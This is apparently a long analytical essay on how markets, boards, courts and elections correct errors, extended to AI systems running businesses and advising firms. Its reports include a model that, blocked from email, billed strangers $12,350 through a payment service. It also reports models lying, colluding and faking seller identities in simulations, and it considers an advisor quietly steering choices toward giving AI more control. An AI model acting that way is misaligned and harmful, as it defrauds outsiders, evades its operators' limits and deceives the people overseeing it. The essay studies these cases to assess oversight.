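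Governments do not choose at random which firms to sell. Suppose half of a country's state firms earn 8% on their capital and half earn 2%. If the government sells the better half first, the privatised firms will earn six percentage points more than the remaining state firms, even if ownership has no effect on returns. Nandini Gupta, John Ham and Jan Svejnar (2008) found that the Czech government sold its more profitable firms first. Comparing each firm with its own past removes this problem but leaves others. A government may cut a firm's workforce and cancel its debts just before the sale, and a privatised monopoly can raise its profit by raising its prices.

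David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy (2006) dealt with much of this by following nearly every state-owned manufacturer in four countries for many years and allowing for each firm's own productivity trend. They estimated that privatisation raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, and lowered it by 3% in Russia. Sales to foreign owners raised productivity by 18% to 35% in all four countries. A broader review of the former communist countries by Saul Estrin and colleagues (2009) also found that foreign owners mostly improved firms, while domestic owners improved them in central Europe but had no effect or a harmful one in the former Soviet Union.

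These results fit the management scores, because foreign owners are usually multinationals. Private ownership alone explains less. Germà Bel, Xavier Fageda and Mildred Warner (2010) found no consistent saving from private provision when they combined studies of refuse collection and water supply. A town usually has one water company, whoever owns it, so customers cannot switch to a rival.

### The soft budget constraint

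The Hungarian economist János Kornai offered an explanation that does not depend on ownership. In the 1970s, he noticed that state factories in socialist Hungary hardly ever closed when they lost money, because the state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. He called this a soft budget constraint. An organisation has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs from its own income or fail.

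Expecting a rescue weakens the incentive to repair a mistake. Suppose a factory's managers could prevent a loss of L by spending C on a reorganisation, and the state covers a fraction s of any loss. The reorganisation pays for the factory only if

(1 − s)L > C.

Suppose a factory is losing 20 million forints and could end the loss with a reorganisation that costs it 5 million. The reorganisation pays if the state covers less than 75% of losses. At 80%, the factory would save only 4 million, so its managers have no financial reason to reorganise. Soft budgets also hide errors. Kornai and Ágnes Matits found that Hungarian taxes and subsidies evened out profits so much that what a firm kept bore little relation to what it had earned.

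Mark Duggan's study of Californian hospitals (2000) separates the effect of soft budgets from that of lacking a profit motive. In 1990 the state began paying hospitals extra for treating large numbers of poor patients. Private hospitals responded by admitting more of the poor patients who were profitable to treat. Charitable hospitals, which have no shareholders but must balance their books, did so as readily as for-profit ones. Public hospitals did not respond, because the local governments that owned them kept the extra money by cutting their own funding for the hospitals.

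Private firms can have soft budgets too, as General Motors did in 2009 and Japan's zombie firms did for a decade. Bloom, Genakos and their co-authors describe a less obvious case in family firms that have paid off their debts. Suppose a family owns a factory outright that it could sell for £100 million, and could earn 8% a year by investing the proceeds elsewhere. If the factory makes £2 million a year, the family gives up £6 million a year by not selling, yet the firm never runs short of cash. The family is subsidising its own firm much as Hungary's government subsidised its factories. This may help explain why family-run firms score below state-owned ones.

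### English hospitals and marginal seats

If soft budgets and weak competition matter more than ownership, competition should improve organisations that stay publicly owned. Bloom, Propper and colleagues tested this on English public hospitals in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015), using interviews with 161 managers and doctors in the heart and orthopaedic departments of 100 hospitals.

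Comparing hospitals that have many rivals nearby with those that have few could give a misleading estimate of how competition affects management. A well-run hospital may have taken so many patients from nearby hospitals that they closed, which would make competition look harmful. Competition could also look helpful because big cities have many hospitals and may attract better managers. The study therefore needed something that changed the number of rivals without otherwise affecting management.

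In England the central government decides which public hospitals open and close, and it avoids closing them where it expects a tight election. Voters in Wyre Forest had shown the electoral risk after Kidderminster's hospital lost its emergency department in 2000. In the 2001 election Richard Taylor, a retired doctor, stood as an independent to defend the hospital and beat the sitting Labour MP, a junior minister, by more than 17,000 votes.

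Hospitals surrounded by marginal constituencies therefore tend to have more rivals. To use invented numbers, if hospitals near many marginal seats have half a rival more than other hospitals, and their management scores are 0.2 standard deviations higher, the method estimates that each additional rival raises scores by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4 standard deviations. The published estimate was roughly the same. Deaths after emergency heart attacks also fell by about a tenth with each additional rival. The effect was larger than a simple comparison of hospitals would suggest.

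The method fails if governments favour marginal areas in other ways that improve hospitals, for instance by sending them more money or better managers. The study adjusted for differences between areas. It also looked at state schools, which a government seeking votes would presumably favour too, and found no sign that schools did better in marginal areas.

An extra rival raised scores by about twice the average gap between public and private organisations, measured in standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that a public hospital would gain more from a nearby competitor than from a new owner. Competition could work without the threat of bankruptcy because doctors could refer patients elsewhere, and officials could more easily spot a poor hospital when there was another nearby to compare it with.

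The same study shows how elections can block a correction. Ministers who fear losing a marginal seat may keep its hospital open regardless of its quality, because voters notice a closure at once but seldom know how many patients would have survived at a better hospital. The improvement at neighbouring hospitals was a side effect. The estimate also leaves out what taxpayers spent to keep the extra hospitals open.

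Competition has also made English hospitals worse. In the 1990s they competed for contracts partly on price, and buyers could see waiting times but had no published death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) found that hospitals facing more competition cut waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died. A reform in 2006 fixed prices and let patients choose their hospital, and Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that competition then saved lives. With prices fixed, hospitals could no longer win contracts by saving money on care that buyers did not measure.

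### The checks side by side

The checks on firms and governments differ in how often they can act, what they can detect and how much researchers know about them. "Unknown" means there seems to be no good estimate.

| Check | Interval | Error it can see | Chance of action | Typical delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of plants | Continuous | High costs, lost customers | 18% in five years for very badly run plants | Half close within about 17 years | Census data on American plants |
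| Lenders | When a payment is due or a loan condition broken | Shortage of cash | Default: about 4% a year with a speculative rating, 0.1% with an investment-grade one | Unknown before distress, then 15 to 20 months | S&P; Gilson, John and Lang |
| Hostile takeovers | Any time | Value well above the share price | At most about 0.1% a year since 1995 | Unknown | Cain and colleagues |
| Activist funds | Any time | Value a campaign could raise | Unknown; 52% of specific demands succeed at least in part | Unknown | Burkart and Lee |
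| Boards | Any time | Poor results, including bad luck | 2% of chief executives a year openly, 4% to 5% with quiet exits | Unknown | Taylor; Jenter and Lewellen |
| Quarterly reports | Three months | Falling profit | Unknown | 40 to 45 days to publish, then unknown | SEC |
| National elections | Two to five years | Recent, visible harm | 4% of US House members, a third of sitting presidents | Unknown | American election results |
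| Parliaments and parties | Any time | Scandal, expected defeat | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Courts | When someone sues | Unlawful acts | Unknown | Days for an emergency order, often over a year for a full case | American travel ban |
| Auditors | When they pick a programme | Waste, fraud | Unknown; three violations cost Brazilian mayors almost 14 points | Unknown | Ferraz and Finan |
| The press | When someone leaks | Hidden wrongdoing | Unknown | Unknown; 15 years for Britain's post office convictions | *Computer Weekly* |
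| Bond markets | Continuous | Threats to repayment, inflation | Unknown | Unknown; 24 days for the 2022 mini-budget | Cunliffe |
| Moving away | Any time | Waste above the cost of moving | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Closure of agencies | Any time | Often none | Just under 4% a year | Unknown | Lewis; James and colleagues |
| Rival public hospitals | Continuous | Poor care that others notice | Unknown; 0.4 standard deviations per rival | One to five years, by the researchers' judgement | Bloom and colleagues; Scur and colleagues |

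In the waiting-time formula, T(1/p − 1/2), p is the chance that a check will act on an organisation that is in error. Only the plant data come close to measuring this. For a very badly run plant, T is five years and p is 18%, so the average wait for closure is about 25 years. Half of such plants close within 17 years, but the average is longer because a minority last for many decades.

Researchers know how many leaders leave their jobs but not how many should have, so a comparison has to apply the same assumption to each group. Suppose half of all chief executives, presidents and House members should go, and only people in that half are removed. Their chance of removal is then twice the overall rate. If 4.5% of all chief executives are removed each year, those who should go stay for an average of about 11 years before removal, compared with 4 years for presidents and 24 for House members.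 On these assumptions, the boards of large companies remove failing leaders more slowly than American voters remove failing presidents, but faster than voters remove failing House members. The presidential figure rests on only twelve elections, and assuming that nobody loses a job unfairly makes both boards and voters look more accurate than they are.

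## Which errors of an AI advisor show up in profit and loss

A decision is AI-steered if an AI system largely determines its content, whether or not a human signs it. Such a decision faces the same outside checks as any other, and what they can catch depends on how and when the decision affects the accounts. Bad advice can lose money soon, lose money years later, earn money by harming outsiders, or serve the advisor's own goals at no visible cost.

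| Bad advice | What could stop it at a firm | What could stop it in a government |
|---|---|---|
| Loses money soon | Owners, directors and lenders who read the accounts; then bankruptcy | Auditors; bond markets if the loss is huge; the next election |
| Loses money years later | Investors or directors who know of the decision and foresee the loss | Auditors, the press and the opposition; voters if the damage comes before an election |
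| Earns money or votes by harming outsiders | Courts, regulators, the press; customers if they are the victims | Courts, the press; voters if enough of them care about the victims |
| Serves the advisor's goal at no visible cost | Only someone who examines the advice itself | Only someone who examines the advice itself |

Firms have the clearest advantage over governments in correcting bad AI advice when the advice soon loses money. A government has no profit figure in which the error would show up, and it can cover the loss out of taxes.

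### Losses that owners notice in weeks

Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, has produced several quick corrections. In 2025 it helped the AI developer Anthropic open a small shop in its San Francisco office, run by a version of Anthropic's Claude model. According to Anthropic, the shop lost money, and employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The two companies then switched to a newer model and changed the set-up. A year after the shop opened, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, who is not a neutral judge, told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better.

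In April 2026 Andon Labs put Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about a month later the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was for setup, but Gemini had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Gemini eventually lost $6,000, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, and Andon Labs then replaced it with OpenAI's GPT.

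In both cases the owner stepped in before the business failed. The losses were plain, and there was one obvious thing to blame. An AI system advising one department of a large company would be harder to blame, because its advice would be mixed up with the work of hundreds of other people. But a human manager who had to approve each order might have rejected the gloves.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

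Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested newer models in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business. The models had to think of a product, build a website, advertise, sell to real customers and deliver within 24 hours. They could not send unsolicited messages.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, excluding the cost of running the models. GPT ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business, though it sold nothing. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203. Gemini made the other sale and lost an average of $256.

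The ranking is weak evidence of which model is the best manager. Claude's losses ranged from $95 to $503 and GPT's from $18 to $254. With five businesses per model, the $113 gap between their average losses has a standard error of about $88, so it could easily be due to chance.

Three days is also too short to tell a bad business from a new one. Websites and advertisements cost money before any customer arrives, and most human founders would also have lost money after 77 hours. Only 1.7% of clicks on Claude's advertisements led to a purchase, against about 4% for a typical business run by people, and this is better evidence of weak selling than the early loss.

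The trial shows that an owner can see a loss quickly but could badly misread it. An owner who chose an advisor on these results would keep the one that had sold nothing. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, and Andon Labs thought this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. Inaction would have looked worse over a longer period. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of a year in the vending-machine business, GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average.

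### Five hundred days in charge of a start-up

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 somewhat older models a longer test. Each model ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large clients. It had to infer how satisfied customers were from sales, cancellations and social media posts. If cash fell below zero, the company went bankrupt and the simulation ended.

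Each model had three attempts, and 25 of the 48 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any attempt with more money than they started with: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million in its best attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. A simple set of fixed rules that used no AI model made $15.8 million, although Chen and colleagues chose those rules after trying many versions in the same simulation.

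Bankruptcy stopped the worst managers quickly. Grok 4.20, for example, lasted 36 days on average. But bankruptcy never stopped Kimi K2.6, which survived all 500 days in every attempt even though its best attempt lost 96% of the money. Directors who read the accounts could have dismissed it long before the end.

### What bankruptcy can guarantee

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions bankruptcy removes AI agents that overestimate their own worth. The agents all use the same language model but have different instructions. At each step of a task, the agents whose instructions fit the situation bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, then collects any reward from the task plus the next winner's bid. An agent therefore profits if it leaves the task in a state that others will pay to take over.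 Agents that run out of money drop out, and new ones with altered instructions replace them.

Let V* be the most that any suitable agent could expect to earn by acting in a given situation. Let β be the highest bid among the agents that keep winning there and never go bankrupt. A new agent bids above the current highest bid by a small amount, at most ε, so that it gets at least one chance to act. The theorem states that in the long run

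V* − ε ≤ β ≤ V*.

The upper limit holds because an agent that bids too much loses money on average. If it starts with 100 and bids 12 for a turn worth 10, it goes bankrupt after about 50 turns. The lower limit holds because, if the highest bid were well below V*, a capable newcomer could outbid everyone and still profit.

The proof assumes that the same situation keeps coming back, that the rewards for each action don't drift over time, and that capable newcomers keep arriving. A firm deciding on a merger or a new factory can't count on any of these. When the assumptions roughly hold, the method can work well. On a set of competition math problems, a population of agents limited to short answers improved from 15.9% correct to 57.0%, while a single unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9%.

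Qi and colleagues also prove that bankruptcy removes "malicious" agents, but they define a malicious agent only as one that bids more than it earns. An agent that bids 9, earns 10 and passes customers' details to a stranger would gain one unit a turn and stay in business. Colluding agents can also survive if the group as a whole covers its costs.

### When price wars leave one seller

Bankruptcy can also remove most of the firms in a market without improving how the rest behave. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated markets in which five AI-run firms sold the same product for 365 days. Each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest.

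When Gemini 3 Flash ran all five firms in a simulated market, they undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 87% of them went bankrupt. The bankruptcy rate was 67% with GPT 5.4 and zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where prices settled at about 1.9 times cost. Each result comes from three simulations, or 15 firms.

In the Gemini markets, the surviving firm then raised its price to an average of 3.4 times cost. Bankruptcy had removed the firms that charged too little, but it did not stop the survivor from overcharging customers. The same model ran every firm in a market, so the failures did not replace one approach to pricing with another. The simulation also did not allow new firms to enter, though high prices in a real market might attract some.

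### Losses that come after the profit

In CEO-Bench, costs appear at once, but customers may take weeks to leave. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through one attempt, but its best completed attempt ended with only $33,000. Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of its best attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420, but both finished with far more cash than they started with. The score counted only cash on day 500, so it didn't penalize either model for leaving behind a company without customers. An executive who plans to leave on a known date can be similarly tempted to neglect what happens to the company afterward.

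If investors foresee that a decision will raise profit now but lower it later, they can mark down the company's shares before the losses arrive. Suppose an AI system advises a company to cut product testing, which raises profit by £10 million a year for three years and lowers it by £15 million every year after that. At a discount rate of 8%, investors who foresee both effects will value the company £123 million lower. Investors who see only the first year's increase, and expect it to last, will value the company £125 million higher. In the second case the share price rises because of the mistake, and the board may trust the advisor more as a result.

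A government can also win an election on savings of this kind, as in the flood-defence example, but outsiders may be more likely to discover the decision behind them. A government usually has to publish its budget and defend it in parliament, and opponents gain from attacking it. A company can keep most of its internal decisions private, and its shareholders may never learn that it tests its products less.

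### Profit at other people's expense

Some bad advice raises profit from the start and keeps it high. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told it to make as much money as it could. Over 72 hours the models sent 2,797 emails and made no sales to customers. When email services blocked Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it began using a payment company to send invoices instead, and billed strangers $12,350 for work they had never ordered.

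The accounts contained no warning about these invoices, because they cost almost nothing to send and any payment would have counted as revenue. Bottleneck Labs learned of the problem from recipients' complaints, then halted the run and cancelled the invoices. The complaints worked because recipients knew they had received a bad email and could reply to it. Victims of a secret price cartel, by contrast, may never learn that they overpaid.

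Models have also done well in simulated markets by behaving unethically. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes a July 2026 TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 had lied and colluded its way to the best result in Andon Labs' vending simulation. An owner who compared advisors by profit alone would have chosen that model.

Fines can turn harm to outsiders into a loss for the firm, but only if they are large enough. If a cartel earns a firm $10 million and the authorities have a 20% chance of discovering it, the fine must be more than $50 million for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

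Reputation can also limit what a cheat earns. In another part of *Agent Bazaar*, 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 AI buyers, and one cheat secretly controlled some of the sellers and described poor cars as good ones. Even when the cheat controlled nine of the 12 sellers, it took only 10% to 17% of the revenue, because buyers avoided many of its offers. But whenever one of its false identities earned a bad enough reputation, the cheat replaced it with a new one that had a fresh rating, so buyers could trace the fraud to a seller but could not make the sanction last. Buyers also became warier of every seller, and their purchase offers fell from about ten per round when the cheat controlled three sellers to six when it controlled nine.

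A government can profit from harm in the same sense if an AI system refuses benefits to people entitled to them. It saves money, and most voters are unaffected. The people refused can go to court or to a newspaper, but Britain's Post Office convictions show that even victims with a strong case may wait many years for redress.

### How a market selected for wrong answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on how a market affects something it doesn't price. The experiment used 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), without a calculator.

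Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or fragment of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero was bankrupt. The experimenters then picked one of the five most profitable agents at random, had Claude rewrite its instructions with some variation, and gave them to a new agent.

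Nobody told the agents about the payments or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. Any improvement between generations therefore had to come from which agents survived and how Claude rewrote their instructions.

At the start, agents in both markets got about 37% of the sums right and wrote about 310 tokens per answer. The average agent was therefore losing 215 units a round in the market with fines for errors (100 minus 63% of 500) and about 210 in the market with a charge for tokens. At those rates, it would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either market.

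After 25 rounds, agents in the market that fined agents for errors got 94% of the sums right. Their instructions by then included lines such as "Double-check your calculations". In the market that charged for tokens, agents wrote about half as much as before and got only 10% right. One of their instructions read "You are a silent calculator". In eight of this market's ten runs, every remaining agent descended from the same one of the original 20.

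Selection for short answers also spread wrong answers, although nobody had rewarded them. Claude solves long sums more reliably when it writes out the steps, so the instructions that saved tokens also produced errors. Across all 1,751 agents in the study, accuracy and the number of tokens had a correlation of 0.82. Selection for low costs can similarly spread the dumping of waste.

Claude's rewriting might change the instructions in a particular direction even without selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral control with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of others, also chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, a rise of that size could be chance, but Claude may also tend to write more careful instructions whenever it rewrites them.

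The neutral control suggests that part of the rise to 94% may be due to the rewriting, although the control replaced agents almost three times as often as the market that fined errors, so it had more opportunity to drift towards better answers. The control also makes the fall to 10% more striking, because that market replaced agents about as often and finished 57 percentage points lower. Selection there seems to have overcome the drift.

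A task this simple cannot show how often real markets behave this way. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of sum, and they adjusted some of the settings after a trial run. Their agents did not trade or compete for customers. Above all, a real customer who found that nine answers in ten were wrong would stop paying. The experiment is closer to work that nobody checks, such as a long report that a manager commissions but never reads closely. Most users of AI do pay for tokens in some form, though, so the pressure to save them also exists outside the experiment.

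Fining wrong answers as well would probably have helped, though someone would first have to notice that they were wrong. The agents that ended up careful wrote an average of 283 more tokens per answer than those that ended up terse, and were right 84 percentage points more often. If these averages held, the careful agents would be more profitable once the fine per error exceeded about 337 times the charge per token (283/0.84).

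### Goals that cost the firm nothing

An AI advisor can be misaligned without giving advice that loses money. Suppose a company regularly asks an AI system to choose between equally cheap and reliable suppliers, and the system always picks the one whose software gives AI systems more control over the company's orders. Each choice is defensible, and profit is the same either way.

Strong competition can limit how much an advisor diverts to its own goal if the diversion reduces its earnings. In *Economy of Minds*, an agent whose private goal reduces its earnings by d per turn can afford to bid at most V* − d, while the highest surviving bid is at least V* − ε. If d is larger than ε, other agents will outbid it in the long run. If d is zero, the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to be outbid, however long the competition lasts.

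Real firms are under much weaker pressure than those agents, and their small losses are hard to distinguish from luck. In the earlier example of a weak chief executive, it took 25 years of accounts to distinguish a loss of two percentage points a year from luck. On the same assumptions, it would take 10,000 years to detect a diversion that cost a tenth of a point a year.

Someone who examined the advice could find the pattern much sooner. Suppose the advisor should favour each side equally in close decisions, but picks the side that suits its goal 60% of the time. A standard statistical test would have about an 80% chance of detecting this after 200 such decisions. The examiner would need a record of those decisions and some idea of which goal to look for.

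Shareholders and voters rarely have either. A government may be slightly easier to examine, because many national audit offices have a legal right to see how a ministry reached its decisions. A company's outside auditors mainly check whether its accounts are accurate, and in this example the accounts would be accurate.

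## Copied decision-makers, shared models and faster decisions

Selection changed the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment within 25 rounds because each new agent got its instructions from a profitable one. Human firms cannot pass on their strengths so exactly, which is one reason markets improve them slowly. Firms run by AI could, but rivals that copy or rent the same AI system will tend to make the same mistakes, and competition can favour one firm over another only where they differ.

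### Firms that can be copied

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a company in which every worker and manager is an AI system. The company could make thousands of copies of its best engineer, or copy a whole team that had worked well and give it another product to build. Copies of the chief executive could replace the middle managers and send what they learned back to a central version. Patel gives 25% odds that such firms will work roughly this way.

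Exact copying would remove the slippage that held back better firms in the earlier model of inheritance. But even without slippage, a better type of firm that grew 5% a year faster than its rivals would take 88 years to go from 10% of the industry to 90%. Copying makes selection fast only if it also lets good firms expand fast. If a successful firm could rent computers instead of hiring and training people, and so grew 100% a year faster than its rivals, the same change would take about four and a half years.

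Patel quotes Branwen's essay and, like him, expects profit and loss to remain the outer test of a firm's plans. He also expects firms to grow much larger, because copies of one system can work together more cheaply than separate companies can. That would weaken the test, because a firm that makes what it used to buy can no longer compare its costs with suppliers' prices, and its profit figure reflects the combined result of even more decisions.

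Patel also concedes a large problem, which is that the AI running the firm would know almost everything about it while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". He thinks conflicts of interest inside the firm would disappear, since every copy would work for the company's profit. But if the original had some other goal, every copy would have it too. A company with 200,000 human employees usually has some who object to what it is doing, and occasionally one talks to a journalist or a regulator. A workforce of copies might include nobody who objects.

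### AI-run companies that can be sued

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful about what selection would do. They start with the problem that a court has nobody to punish if a group of AI agents breaks into a computer network and some of the agents stop existing minutes later. They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. An AI could act for it only with a digital key, and could give other AIs weaker keys, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100.

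They argue that competition would turn A-corps into organisations with one coherent set of goals. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so the holder of the main key has good reason to share control only with AIs that want the same things. Some key holders will choose badly, and their A-corps will spend their money on conflicting goals, run out of it and close. The surviving A-corps will act as a unit, and a court can influence them by taking their assets, even if none of the AIs inside cares about the law.

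The keys would help with attribution, a step where correction often stalls. Each action would carry a signature that investigators could trace to whoever had granted the permission. Few human companies keep such a complete record of who decided what.

But this kind of competition rewards A-corps whose AIs share a profitable goal, whether or not the goal is harmful. Holding an A-corp accountable therefore depends on the courts, which can take only what it owns. Suppose an A-corp with $1 million considers a plan with a 90% chance of earning $200,000 and a 10% chance of doing $50 million of damage. The A-corp gains $80,000 on average, because it can lose no more than its $1 million, while the damage to others averages $5 million. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue the human owners of an A-corp that holds too little money, which would deter owners who can pay and whom the courts can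 reach.

They also consider an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. They reply that A-corps would give such an AI a lawful way to pursue its goals, and that other A-corps would have reason to resist it because they profit from trade and order. The second reply is weaker if most A-corps run on the same model.

### Ten firms and one model

Suppose ten competing firms face the same decision, and each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. On average two of them err, whether they decide separately or all follow one AI model. But if they all follow one model, a firm that errs has no rival that got the decision right.

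| How the ten firms decide | Chance that all ten err | If one firm errs, chance that some rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 1 in 10 million | Almost 100% |
| Five follow model A and five model B, whose errors are unrelated | 4% | 80% |
| The same, but the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| All follow one model | 20% | 0% |

If the error costs £10 million and the firms decide separately, each with a 20% chance of making it, a firm that errs does £8 million worse than its rivals, which lose £2 million on average. Customers can switch to a better firm, and investors can see that the problem is specific to this one. If all ten firms follow one model, they err together and the gap is zero, so the market can't select the better firms, as with the British newspapers and their enormous pages.

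The firms would still lose money, and lenders would notice. But a loss that hits a whole industry at once looks like a slump. Boards might then dismiss every chief executive or none, and a government is more likely to rescue ten failing firms than one. Similarly, voters can judge a governor by comparing the state's performance with the country's, but not if every governor has taken the same bad advice.

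The table also suggests that adding a second model with unrelated errors is a fairly easy way to restore most of the check. How well this works in practice depends heavily on how unrelated the errors of real models are.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so firms that choose the best model available may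 make similar mistakes.

They also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75 to the power of 20). Some overlap in rejections is desirable, because 20 good recruiters would also turn down many of the same people.

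Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, including some from 2026, in a newer study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how similarly two models write by checking how much space a compression program saves when it stores their texts together. They then counted the wrong answers the two models shared on ten other tests, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167, and pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.086. Choosing a second model that writes differently may therefore cut the shared errors by about half, though the study shows only a correlation.

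Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, doubt that such figures reveal much about the models. Two students who both miss the hardest question in an exam don't necessarily think alike. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement vanished from the two collections of answers that Kim and colleagues had used, and some of it turned negative. But their correction can also hide real similarity. Although OpenAI's models surely have much in common, applying the correction to them alone left almost no excess agreement, because any question they all missed counted as hard.

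If every firm's model gets the same question wrong, no firm gains on its rivals, whatever the cause. But the cause does matter for judging whether AI has made things worse, because human advisers get hard questions wrong too. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a shift "from idiosyncratic human error toward systematic model error", and forecasting provides some evidence for this. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 questions about future events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. At 0.77, the average of three forecasts is about as informative as 1.2 independent ones.

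That comparison is imprecise, because a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who both say 50% have perfectly correlated errors even if 50% was the right forecast. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, after ChatGPT appeared. He found none, though his test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

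### Three suppliers

Most business spending on AI models goes to a few companies. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses pay for direct access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. By its figures, the chance that two random dollars of this spending went to the same supplier rose from about 28% in 2025 to 41% in 2026.

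Other measures rank the same three suppliers differently. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey of 162 companies. OpenAI's was the main platform for running AI agents at 33% of them, Google's at 24% and Anthropic's at 11%, so nearly a third mainly used something else.

Many firms pay more than one AI supplier. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks customers of Ramp, an American company that handles business spending. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind, so at least 28.6% must have paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8). An earlier update, Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the overlap at 16%. A firm with two suppliers can compare their advice before acting, but many firms don't because they buy one model for their engineers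 and another for their sales staff.

Rivals may also use the same model in different ways. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies. Only one firm can patent a compound, so firms using the same program to rank compounds would still have reason to pursue different ones. In a simulated freight market, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that AI agents agreed to an extreme degree on the first day. Whether they kept agreeing depended on the rules of the market, because prices and capacity responded to what the agents did. Asking a model for more options also adds variety. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a pool of 100 AI product ideas covered a narrower range than human ideas did, but a pool of 1,000 covered nearly the same range.

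However, language models can be bad at giving different answers even when they are rewarded for it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models tasks such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from another player. Two people gave the same answer 3.5% of the time. Two copies of the same model did so 27% of the time, even though they often correctly wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure. Pairs of different models matched less often than pairs of copies, but more often than pairs of people.

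### Errors that outrun the calendar

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician installing new trading software had missed one of the firm's eight servers, which still held a program Knight had stopped using years before. The new set-up switched that program on, and it made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders. Investors put in $400 million within days to keep Knight in business, and a rival, Getco, took it over the following year.

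Hardly any firm has paid for a mistake as quickly as Knight did. Every share it bought had a market price, so its staff could see the loss within minutes, and nobody could argue that the trades would eventually pay off. A decision to cut research has no market price, and managers can dispute for years what the firm would have earned without the cut. Knight also bore nearly all of the loss itself. If the faulty program had instead overcharged customers by a cent a share, the firm might have run it for months.

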